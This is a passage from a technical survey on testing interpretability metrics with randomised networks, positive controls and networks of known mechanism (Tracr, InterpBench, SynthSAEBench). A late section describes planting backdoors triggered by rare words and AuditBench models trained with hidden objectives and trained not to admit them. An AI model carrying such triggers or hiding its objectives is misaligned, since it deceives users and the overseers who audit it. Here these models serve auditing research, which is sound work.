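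| Randomise the weights layer by layer | The score does not depend on the layers that supposedly hold the mechanism |
| Randomise the whole network | The input data and the architecture are enough to produce the score |
| Use a partly trained checkpoint | Early training, such as learning which words are frequent, is enough to produce the score |

A researcher can shuffle only the labels that a probe learns to predict and leave the network unchanged, which tests the probe. Training a new network on shuffled labels instead tests whether the metric responds to what the network learned. A training checkpoint is a useful control only if the network does not yet show the behaviour in question, so the researcher has to test for that behaviour first.

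A score above zero on a random network can be correct, because random weights scramble an input without necessarily erasing the information in it. Two sentences that enter a random layer as different vectors will usually leave it as different vectors, so a probe that learns to tell them apart is detecting information the layer does carry. Whether this counts against the metric depends on the written claim. The result is compatible with "this layer carries information about sentiment", but "training taught the network to compute sentiment" requires the trained network to score clearly above the random one.

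### Saliency maps

The best-known early tests of this kind used image classifiers. A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by its relevance to the classifier's answer, and researchers had often judged these maps by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the classifier at all. They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and randomised its weights in 17 steps from the output layer down. After each step, they compared the new map with the original using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity. They also randomised single layers and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classified images of handwritten digits and clothing.

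*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also trained its smaller networks on shuffled labels until they fitted more than 95% of those labels. Such a network has memorised arbitrary answers and can only guess on new images, so its saliency maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients to weight the activations of the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU, failed. Its maps hardly changed as the weights became random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. An early version of the paper called the method completely invariant to randomised weights, but an erratum in the *sanity checks saliency* code repository withdraws the word "completely".

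In maps from two other methods, Integrated Gradients and the product of input and gradient, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized. The absolute values of these maps also remained rank-correlated with those of the original maps. When the signs were included, however, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

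Multiplying gradients by the input explains the split between absolute and signed scores. If four pixels have values (0, 0, 0.9, 0.5) and their gradients are drawn uniformly at random between -1 and 1, the average absolute scores are (0, 0, 0.45, 0.25). These scores reproduce the original picture at half brightness, although their signs are random, and a viewer may mistake the picture for an explanation. The head score of Michel and colleagues is also the absolute value of an activation times a gradient. It could therefore partly follow the size of the activations, so a randomised network is a sensible control for it.

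*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) finds that the outcome of these tests depends on the data, so a method that fails on one set of images may pass on another. Its experiments use images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and two classifiers, one trained to identify the digit and the other the shape. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed this modified test. Their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. When an image contains only one object, a map of the evidence for the label looks much like a map of the image itself, so the original test could barely distinguish them.

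### SAE features in untrained language models

Researchers often rate an SAE by how well a language model can describe its features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson et al., 2025) tests whether this rating depends on the network having learned anything. In the paper's version, a language model describes a feature from passages that activate it strongly, then judges whether the tokens marked in a set of passages fit that description. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance.

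They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with four alternatives:

- a model with every weight matrix redrawn at random, keeping the matrix's original mean and variance
- the same, but with the original token embeddings and output matrix
- the model before its first training step
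- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped, and only the noise-fed model stayed near chance. Measures of SAE reconstruction accuracy showed a broadly similar pattern. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower, so the test can separate trained from random networks in some settings.

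The method of randomising also mattered, as networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained network more than the model before training did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because redrawing preserved the size of the weights, which training changes. If a random network's weights differ in size from the trained network's, a metric can therefore look sensitive to learning when it is only sensitive to the size of the weights.

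Their explanation for the high scores starts with the text itself. Any given concept appears in few passages, so the input may already be a sum of a few active features from a long list. In their simplified model the input is x = D·z + noise, where z is the list and D assigns a direction to each feature. A random matrix W turns this into

W·x = (W·D)·z + W·noise,

which contains the same active features along new directions. An SAE can find those directions although W has learned nothing. They also found signs that random networks with ReLUs make their inputs sparser, and left open which effect matters more.

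The features of random networks tended to respond to a single token, such as "trainers" or "papers", which made them easy for a language model to describe. Heap and colleagues measured this with the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens, which is 0 for a feature active on one token and 3 bits for a feature spread evenly over eight. Average entropy rose with depth in the trained network but not in the random ones. Entropy alone does not measure abstraction, since it was also consistently high in the noise-fed control. The trained network differed in having some features with both high entropy and good descriptions, a difference that is not visible in the average description score.

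The description score also changed little with the quality of the SAE. On the model with one billion parameters, a tiny SAE with four features active at a time reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard one, yet its description scores were similar. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides a complementary control by comparing trained SAEs with random baselines. Heap and colleagues' result concerns what can be concluded from an average description score. None of this implies that SAEs find nothing in trained networks beyond what they find in random ones, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that.

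### Scores for neuron descriptions

Testing a score for neuron descriptions does not require changing the network. Most such scores compare the neuron's activation on each input with labels that mark which inputs contain the described concept. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests 18 scores by corrupting these labels. The missing-labels test removes each concept label with probability one half, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random inputs until about twice as many inputs are labeled, as if the description were too broad. Either change should lower the score of a correct description, so a score that does not drop fails the test.

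Their introductory example is a neuron that is active on pets. Given pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, it responds to the first three. Recall is the share of the neuron's active inputs that contain the concept, and it is 1 for both "pet" and "animal". Precision is the share of the concept's inputs on which the neuron is active, and it is 1 for both "pet" and "dog". Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs with both the activation and the concept by the number with either. It is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal", so it singles out the right description.

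Oikarinen and colleagues ran the tests on neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell for more than 90% of the neurons in every test.

| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Passed | F1 score, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) |
| Failed the missing-labels test | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUROC, mean activation difference |
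| Failed the extra-labels test | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUROC, Pearson and Spearman correlation on top-and-random samples |
| Failed both | Accuracy, Spearman correlation |
| Inconclusive | WPMI (a score based on mutual information), inverse AUPRC |

The inverse metrics swap the roles of neuron and concept. Recall fell for 98.66% of real neurons when labels were missing and for none when there were extra labels. Precision showed the opposite bias, falling for 45.73% when labels were missing and 99.81% when there were extra labels. Pearson correlation fell for more than 99% in both tests.

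Rare concepts account for most of the failures. Suppose a neuron is active on 1 of 1,000 inputs and the description matches it exactly. Adding one false positive label lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.999 but IoU from 1 to 0.5. SAE features are rarely active by design, so accuracy is an especially poor metric for them. The choice of inputs can also make a metric less sensitive. Pearson correlation passed on uniformly drawn inputs. When half of the inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly, a common way to save money, the correlation fell for only 60.26% of neurons in the extra-labels test.

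Passing the two tests is a minimum requirement for a metric. Oikarinen and colleagues also examined neurons whose concepts they knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier, and measured how well each metric ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, Pearson correlation scored 0.877 and cosine similarity 0.867. F1 and IoU, which passed both tests, scored 0.814, only slightly above precision, which failed one test and scored 0.804. Spearman correlation scored 0.085. The tests therefore screen out some very poor metrics but only roughly predict how the better ones rank.

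### A statistical test against random computation

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of comparisons.

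The test applies the whole interpretability method to the trained network, which gives a score T, and then to B randomised networks. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 randomised networks reach T, then p = 4/101, or about 0.04. With B randomised networks, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so getting below 0.05 requires at least 20.

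Méloux and colleagues ran this test on linear probes with B = 100. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did far better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but no layer differed significantly from the randomised networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. For the latitude and longitude of named places, the team used a small Pythia model and randomised everything except its token embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The final layers of the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so training the layers had added something, although much of the geographical information was already in the embeddings.

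The sentiment result does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. The probe read an average over all the tokens in a review, and single words such as "awful" reveal a good deal about its sentiment, even after passing through random layers. A probe for a property that no single word reveals would be a harder test. Méloux and colleagues list other comparisons, including randomised single blocks, random rotations and partly trained checkpoints, each of which tests something different. Their experiments use only randomised weights, so they don't show how much a checkpoint control would change these results.

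### Alignments that fit any algorithm

Some methods test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, which is a stronger claim than a probe makes. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from an algorithm with named intermediate variables and looks for a rotation of a layer's activation vectors that gives each variable its own block of coordinates. To test the rotation, the researcher copies one block from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the output matches the algorithm's prediction. The share of matches is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

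The search risks building the algorithm into the map between the algorithm and the network. Suppose a network reports whether two bits, a and b, differ. Its hidden layer holds a single number, h, equal to -2, 1, 2 and -1 for the inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and the output is 1 when h is positive. One hypothesis is that the hidden layer stores a and a later step compares it with b. A rotation can only flip the sign of a single number, so the researcher can copy either all of h or none of it. Either choice gives this hypothesis an IIA of 0.5 over all 16 pairs of inputs. The rival hypothesis is that the hidden layer already holds the answer, and copying all of h gives it an IIA of 1.

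If the map can be a lookup table, the hypothesis that failed also gets an IIA of 1, although the network is the same. The table translates each value of h into its pair (a, b), replaces a, and translates the new pair back into the matching value of h. This works because h is different for every input, so the table can recover any fact about the input and then select an h that produces the desired output. Random networks usually keep their inputs distinct as well. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem, and Méloux and colleagues cite it for the conclusion that causal alignment methods can produce explanations for random networks in general. A high IIA is therefore informative only if the permitted maps are too simple to perform the hypothesized computation themselves.

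Restricting the map to rotations helps, but a large layer still leaves many rotations to search. When Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS, they tested it on random networks. IIA was near chance in small networks but rose to 0.64 when the hidden layer was 256 times as wide as the input.

They did not repeat this check on BERT, their main example. An unreviewed blog post, *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, runs it on BERT for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The proposed algorithm has two variables, one for negation and one for the relation between the key words, and the search operates on layer 9 (layers are numbered 0 to 11).

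| Condition | IIA |
|---|---|
| Trained network, best of three runs | 0.952 |
| Output classifier randomised | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 randomised | 0.682 |
| Classifier and layers 9 to 11 randomised | 0.551 |
| Whole network randomised | 0.393 |
| Trained network, shuffled target outputs | 0.507 |
| Trained network, random variables in place of the algorithm's | 0.503 |

The fall from 0.952 to 0.551 shows that DAS depends on the trained weights in and above the layer it examines. The value for the fully random network is harder to interpret because it is well below the post's chance level of 0.5. During the layer-by-layer test, the network's F1 score on the task fell to 0.333. A network that always gives the same answer would get this score, averaged over two equally common classes. If the random network did this, it would be too easy a control, because copying activations could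 hardly change its output and no search could have found an alignment.

The last two rows avoid this difficulty because the network still works. They show that the search could not fit arbitrary targets, but arbitrary targets are not plausible rival algorithms. The post leaves for later the harder test of whether the search could fit a plausible rival.

### Similarity measures, where invariance and sensitivity conflict

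Researchers use similarity measures to test whether two layers or two networks represent the same inputs in the same way. These measures must not change with arbitrary differences in coordinates, but they cannot detect any difference that leaves them unchanged.

Let A and B be tables of activations from two layers, with one row per unit and one column per input, after centring. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

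CKA(A, B) = ‖A·B^T‖² / (‖A·A^T‖ · ‖B·B^T‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between units of one layer and units of the other, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) instead looks for a weighted sum of A's units and a weighted sum of B's units that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for further pairs that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations.

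These definitions determine which rewrites of a layer leave each measure unchanged.

| Rewrite of one layer's activations | Linear CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering the units | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Rotating the coordinates | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Multiplying all activations by one positive number | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Stretching a single coordinate | Can change | Unchanged |
| Any other invertible linear map | Can change | Unchanged |

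Rotating a representation doesn't change the sums of squares in CKA's formula, and if every value is multiplied by the same factor, that factor cancels. CCA fits its own weights, so it can undo any invertible linear map by fitting different ones.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes the dispute over whether a similarity metric should ignore every invertible linear map. The argument for ignoring them is that the next linear layer could reverse the map, so the network's output need not change. Critics reply that training is not invariant to such maps, and that a metric that ignores them cannot judge a layer with more units than there are inputs. With 768 units and 100 inputs, for example, an invertible matrix can turn any set of 100 linearly independent vectors into any other such set, so CCA would give a trained layer and random noise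 a perfect similarity score.

CKA has a different weakness, because directions with large variance dominate it. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated directions with variances of 100 and 1, and a copy of the layer lacks the second. The CKA between them is 100² / (√(100² + 1²) · 100), or about 0.99995, while the average canonical correlation falls from 1 to 0.5. CKA would barely change even if the next layer depended on the missing direction.

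Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured both weaknesses on BERT. Their specificity test compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, which a metric should count as similar. Projection-weighted CCA is a variant that gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activations. It placed layer 7 of one network further from layer 7 of the other than from any layer of its own network. CKA could distinguish layer 7 of the second network from layers 4 and 10 of the first. The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which measures the gap left after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, could separate layers once they were four or five apart.

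One sensitivity test deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the measured distance from the original layer exceeded the typical distance between two differently initialised networks. By then, the accuracy of a sentiment probe had already fallen from its initial 80% (chance is 50%).

| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point |
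|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The measure that did worst in one test did best in the other. Ding and colleagues then stopped assuming that differently initialised networks are similar, since some of them behave differently. Instead, they chose a reference from each of several sets of representations and computed the rank correlation between measured distance to the reference and difference in some behaviour, such as probe accuracy. Procrustes performed consistently well across these benchmarks, but no measure did better than chance on one set of networks that differed in their accuracy on unfamiliar data.

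A later benchmark, *ReSi* (2024), applies six tests to 24 similarity measures on graph, language and vision models. It is meant to help researchers choose a measure for a particular domain, architecture or purpose, which fits the mixed results of Ding and colleagues. It does not vary the preprocessing of activations, so its rankings may not hold under different centring or scaling.

### Positive controls

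A low score is evidence that a property is absent only if the metric would have given a high score had the property been present. In the three-unit network, units 1 and 2 can serve as positive controls because both have nonzero outgoing weights. On the input (0.75, 0.5, 2), the output has levelled off at 1, so the gradient is zero and G is (0, 0, 0), whereas A is (0.5, 0.25, 0). Unit 3 is disconnected, but its G of 0 is not evidence of this, because the connected units also score 0.

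*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a similar problem in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model. The metric was meant to show whether a direction, such as the one that separates refusing a request from complying with it, lies within a three-dimensional subspace of moral concepts. It is the fraction of the direction's length that remains after projection onto the subspace. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson held out moral directions one at a time and projected them. For the null, the study used random directions drawn with the same covariance as the model's activations.

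At the token just before the model's reply, the positive controls, which were directions that were moral by construction, scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). A low score for the refusal direction at that position is therefore not evidence about its relation to the moral subspace.

The activations at that token had too few effective dimensions for the metric to distinguish moral directions from random ones. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the number as (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions, and got 14.7. A random direction in d dimensions keeps about √(r/d) of its length when projected onto r of them. With r = 3 and d = 14.7, this is 0.45, about as much as the moral directions kept. In 1,000 dimensions it would be about 0.05, so a moral direction at 0.45 would be easy to recognise.

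The null can also become useless. In Qwen2.5-7B, another open model, a single coordinate held 59% of the variance in one set of measurements. Random directions drawn to match that variance nearly all pointed along this coordinate, and the null's 95th percentile rose to 0.92, so even a real effect could hardly exceed it. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raised the effective dimension from 1.0 to 39. But this fix depends on the choice of axes, as Karasan's rotations showed for parallel analysis. It also did little for OLMo's narrow position, where the null stayed at 0.52.

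Researchers should therefore run the positive control at the same layer and token position, and on the same kind of input, as the measurement they want to interpret. A control that succeeds elsewhere in the network doesn't validate a low score at the place they measured. The evidence for these failures comes from one research programme with four models, and Reblitz-Richardson established each failure on only one or two of them. A low effective dimension does not always invalidate the metric. In GPT-OSS-20B, one of the four models, the effective dimension was low but the positive control still beat the null.

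## Building networks whose mechanism is known

A positive control usually establishes one fact about a network, such as whether a particular unit affects the output. Checking a whole ranking of components requires a network in which each component's function is already known.

One source of such knowledge is a circuit (the set of components behind one behaviour) that researchers have worked out by hand in an ordinary model. The best-known example is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a bag to" with "Mary". But circuits identified this way are an unreliable standard for judging a metric. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, swapped the activations of GPT-2's components between 10,000 sample sentences. Some components outside the published circuit changed the answer more often than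 some inside it. The MLP in the first layer changed it 99.9% of the time, although the original study had not examined that MLP. A metric that correctly ranked this MLP highly would be marked wrong if scored against the published circuit.

The alternative is to build a chosen mechanism into the network. Methods for doing this differ in how much of the network they fix and how closely the result resembles a network trained in the ordinary way.

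### Compiling a program into weights

RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a RASP program into transformer weights without any training.

A RASP variable holds one value for each position in the text. The two built-in variables are `tokens`, which holds the words, and `indices`, which holds their positions counted from 0. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP does. A select operation compares positions in pairs and marks which ones each position attends to, like an attention pattern. An aggregate operation then averages a variable over the marked positions, so select and aggregate together act as an attention head.

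The following program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program, in which `is_x` depends on `tokens`, and `frac_prevs` depends on `is_x` and `indices`.
2. It lists the values that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the text length are finite.
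3. It translates each operation into a block from a library of hand-designed ones. Here `is_x` becomes an MLP, and the select and aggregate operations together become one attention head.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use in any layer.
6. It writes out the weight matrices.

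The compiled network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve of them hold the input, with a separate dimension for each possible token and position, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the text "x a c x", preceded by a marker that opens the sequence, the layers do the following:

| Layer | Operation | `is_x` afterwards | `frac_prevs` afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention 1 | None | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
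| MLP 1 | Writes 1 wherever the token is "x" | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Attention 2 | Averages `is_x` over the positions so far | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | None | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

Attention 1 and MLP 2 do nothing, and are there only because the architecture alternates the two kinds of block, starting with attention.

Real attention gives every position a positive weight, so Tracr can only approximate the select operation, which ignores unselected positions. Selected positions get a raw score of 1, the opening marker gets 1/2 and all other positions get 0. Tracr multiplies these scores by 100 before the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total. At the "c", the three selected positions therefore each receive almost exactly a third of the attention, and the marker receives about e^(-50) times as much as any of them. The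 output is very close to 1/3, the average of 1, 0 and 0 that the program requires. The marker matters only when a program selects no position, because it then receives almost all the attention.

The people who build such a network know the role of every dimension, head and MLP. They also know which layers do nothing, and can use those as negative controls. Lindner and colleagues also compiled larger programs, including one that sorts numbers and one that checks whether brackets match.

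Compiled networks don't look much like trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own axis. They have no normalisation, and RASP cannot express computations that only make a word more or less likely, though these are common in language models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that a compiled network contains only the components its program needs. With few irrelevant components for a metric to rule out, even a crude ranking may look good.

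The compiled weights are also unusually easy to read. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to recover the RASP program from them. It reproduced the program exactly for more than 30% of the test networks, and more than 70% of its programs computed the right function. An interpretability metric could benefit from the same regularity. Lindner and colleagues suggest hiding it by rotating the residual stream, which leaves the output unchanged. If a metric identifies the mechanism only before the rotation, it depends on the original choice of axes.

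They also tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing them. They trained only a matrix that projects the residual stream into fewer dimensions, and kept all the other weights fixed. The training loss penalised errors in the output and differences between each layer's output and the original's. The network for `frac_prevs` could be compressed from 14 dimensions to 6 with no loss of performance. At 8 dimensions, it discarded the inputs for "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need.

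The compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but the cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's averaged only about 0.8. The original stored each number's target position with a separate dimension for each possible position, whereas the compressed network seemed to store it as a single quantity. Training had replaced part of the known mechanism despite a penalty meant to prevent this, and accuracy alone did not reveal the change.

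One can also derive the program from the weights. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes the Transformer Programs of Friedman and colleagues, which are trained by gradient descent under constraints that make the final weights convertible into a readable program. Training determines the algorithm, but the constraints limit it to discrete operations that ordinary transformers don't have to use.

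### Training a network to follow an algorithm

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced interchange intervention training (IIT) as a way to make networks carry out a computation that people already understand. IIT starts with an ordinary trainable network and a chosen algorithm. It assigns the algorithm's variables to components of the network, then trains the network until the components match them. Distributed alignment search, described in the previous section, instead looks for the variables in a network that has already been trained.

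Each training step uses two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the algorithm on the base, but give one variable the value that it has on the source, and record the output.
2. Run the network on the base, but replace the activation of the matching component with its activation on the source.
3. Compute the loss between the two outputs and adjust the network's weights to reduce it. The gradient flows back through both of the network's runs, because both contributed to its output.

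Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1:

h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2, h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.5·x2,

with the answer "true" if h1 + h2 - 1 is positive. The network gets all four inputs right, since only (1, 1) gives a positive value, 0.05. Suppose that h1 is meant to stand for x1, and h2 for x2. Copying h1 from the input (1, 0) into a run on (0, 1) should then produce "true", as if both inputs were 1. The network instead computes 0.45 + 0.5 - 1 = -0.05 and answers "false". On the input (1, 1), each unit had been relying on a small contribution from the other input.

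Each of the two variables has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, so there are 32 possible tests. The network fails 6 of them, so its interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. One training update raised 0.45 to 0.5012, 0.5 to 0.5512 and the constant from -1 to -0.9488, and slightly increased the output weights. The updated network passes all 32 tests, and the swap that failed now gives about 0.13.

Even so, h1 contains 0.05·x2. A perfect score shows that the output responds to swaps as the algorithm predicts, but a component may also hold information other than its variable, which would matter when testing a probe.

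IIT also leaves the rest of the network free. Gupta and colleagues take 3x + 2 as a target function, to be computed by one of three components. The following network would satisfy IIT:

h1 = 3x + 2, h2 = x, h3 = x, y = h1 + h2 - h3.

Copying h1 from x = 4 into a run on x = 1 gives 14 + 1 - 1 = 14, as it should. But copying h2 instead changes the output from 5 to 8, although h2 is supposed to play no part. An importance metric that gave h2 a high score would be correct, but it would count as wrong when scored against the answer key.

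### The strict version and InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues close this gap with strict IIT. At each training step, they also pick a component that has no role in the algorithm, replace its activation on the base input with its activation on the source input, and penalise the network if its output is no longer correct for the base input. A further loss keeps the network accurate without interventions. In the example above, the penalty would push the network to stop using h2 and h3.

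Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers trained this way. Of these, 85 implement RASP programs, which Tracr compiles to provide the target outputs and interventions. The tasks are algorithmic, such as computing the fraction of earlier tokens that are "x", and the outputs are either categories or numbers. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from an existing collection called TracrBench. The last transformer performs a simplified version of the IOI task.

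Gupta and colleagues raised the number of attention heads per layer from the compiled networks' usual one or two to as many as four, so that the networks would include components a metric should reject. They placed each of the program's heads at random among the heads of the same layer. They trained the networks for the 16 main tasks until the networks passed every intervention test on the validation data, for both intended and unintended components. The IOI model has six layers of four heads, but each step of the algorithm is matched to an entire layer, so the model can't be used to test whether a metric picks the right head within a layer.

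*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds labels for what each component in a circuit does to the existing record of which components belong to it. Its benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, labels the roles of 163 components in 84 InterpBench circuits. These circuits are small, with an average of about two labeled components each.

Gupta and colleagues checked the realism of their networks in two ways. First, they compared the weights of one MLP matrix across networks that compute the fraction of "x" tokens. The distribution in the strictly trained network was close to that in an ordinarily trained one and far from that in the network compiled by Tracr. Second, they ran ACDC on all three kinds of network. This circuit-finding method works backwards from the output and discards connections whose removal makes little difference. They then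 set the components ACDC had rejected to their average activations and recorded the accuracy at several thresholds. Across 11 randomly chosen tasks, the accuracy of the strictly trained networks followed that of the ordinarily trained ones more closely than the accuracy of Tracr's networks did.

These checks show that the networks are more realistic than Tracr's, which is a low standard. The same team noticed that the gradients in its networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks scored perfectly on every test. This is a serious concern for any metric that uses gradients.

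### Drawing activations from known features

Validating a metric for sparse autoencoders requires a list of the true features, which small synthetic examples can provide. Suppose two features, f1 and f2, must share a single activation, a = f1 - f2, and the network recovers them as ReLU(a) and ReLU(-a). If f1 is 0.8 and f2 is 0, it recovers both correctly. If both are 0.8, a is 0 and it recovers neither. This works as long as the two features are rarely active together. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and Elhage and colleagues introduced toy models to study it in 2022.

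According to *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), toy experiments with SAEs often have fewer than 10 features, which occur independently. Real concepts are less independent. A text about a golden retriever is also about a dog, and some topics tend to come up together. Other studies have modelled such dependencies, but each created its own dataset, so their results are hard to compare.

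SynthSAEBench replaces these with one large standard model. It has 16,384 features, each a direction of length 1 in a space of 768 dimensions, and it draws each activation vector in four steps:

1. Decide which features are active. Each feature i has a target rate p_i and receives a random number from a standard normal distribution. It becomes active if the number exceeds the value that such numbers exceed with probability p_i. The rates are very unequal, from 40% down to 0.05%, so these thresholds run from about 0.25 to 3.29. Correlating the random numbers makes some features tend to occur together without changing how often each occurs.
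2. Draw a size for each active feature, c_i = ReLU(μ_i + σ_i·ε_i), where ε_i is a new standard normal number. The averages μ_i run from 5 down to 4, and the ReLU prevents negative sizes.
3. Apply the hierarchy. A feature can stay active only if its parent is active, and at most one child of the same parent can be active at a time. If the parent is 20% stronger than its average, the child's size also rises by 20%.
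4. Multiply each feature's direction by its size, and add up the results and a fixed offset.

The hierarchy consists of 128 trees with four children per parent and three levels below the root. Each tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, so the trees contain 10,880 features in total, and another 5,504 are outside them. Because children depend on their parents, they would be active too rarely without a correction. If a child should be active 1% of the time and its parent is active 10% of the time, step 1 has to draw the child at 10%. A second, approximate correction accounts for competition between siblings.

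On average, 34 features are active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the vectors the same length as those in one layer of a small Pythia model. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, which they estimate is about the overlap that a billion features would have in a model with two billion parameters.

The answer key contains the direction of every feature, and which features are active in each sample and how strongly. The vectors don't feed into a network, so they can't be used to test a measure of importance. The model also assumes that every feature is a straight direction. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how correlated they are, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include.

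### Planting a behaviour in a language model

None of these methods produces a full-sized language model, but developers can train a known behaviour into one. One such behaviour is a trojan, or backdoor, a response that appears only after a trigger. Developers plant it by adding training examples that pair the trigger with the response. The model might then recommend a particular product when a prompt contains a certain rare word, and answer normally otherwise. The developers know the trigger and the response, and can write pairs of prompts that differ only in the trigger.

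The developer doesn't know which components detect the trigger. Training may have spread the detection over many layers or reused existing components. Fine-tuning only one layer would show where the weights changed, but the behaviour could still depend on all the others. Image researchers have met the same limit. Lindner and colleagues point out that earlier studies, which tied an image's label to its background, gave only part of a model a known explanation.

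A hidden objective is broader than a trojan, because it can affect many answers and may need no trigger. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't admit to the behaviour when asked directly. They differ in whether they learned it from synthetic documents or demonstrations, and in how strongly they were further trained not to confess.

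An AI agent investigating the models found hidden behaviours more easily in those trained on synthetic documents than in those trained on demonstrations. A metric's success may therefore depend as much on how a behaviour was planted as on what the behaviour is. The agent's most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts, which requires no access to activations. Identifying the hidden behaviour is therefore weak evidence for an interpretability metric unless the metric adds to what prompting alone reveals.

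### Checking the mechanism before using the network

A network can give the right answers through a mechanism other than the intended one, as the compressed sorting network did. Researchers who build a network for this purpose should therefore test it by intervening on the intended components and on all the others before they run any metric on it.

In the three-unit network, the claim might be that units 1 and 2 carry x1 and x2, the output is their sum capped at 1, and unit 3 does not affect the output. On the input (0.25, 0.5, 2), the output is 0.75. If the claim is correct, replacing h1 with its value for x1 = 0.1 should change the output to 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, which it does. Replacing h3 with any other value should leave the output at 0.75, and this also holds.

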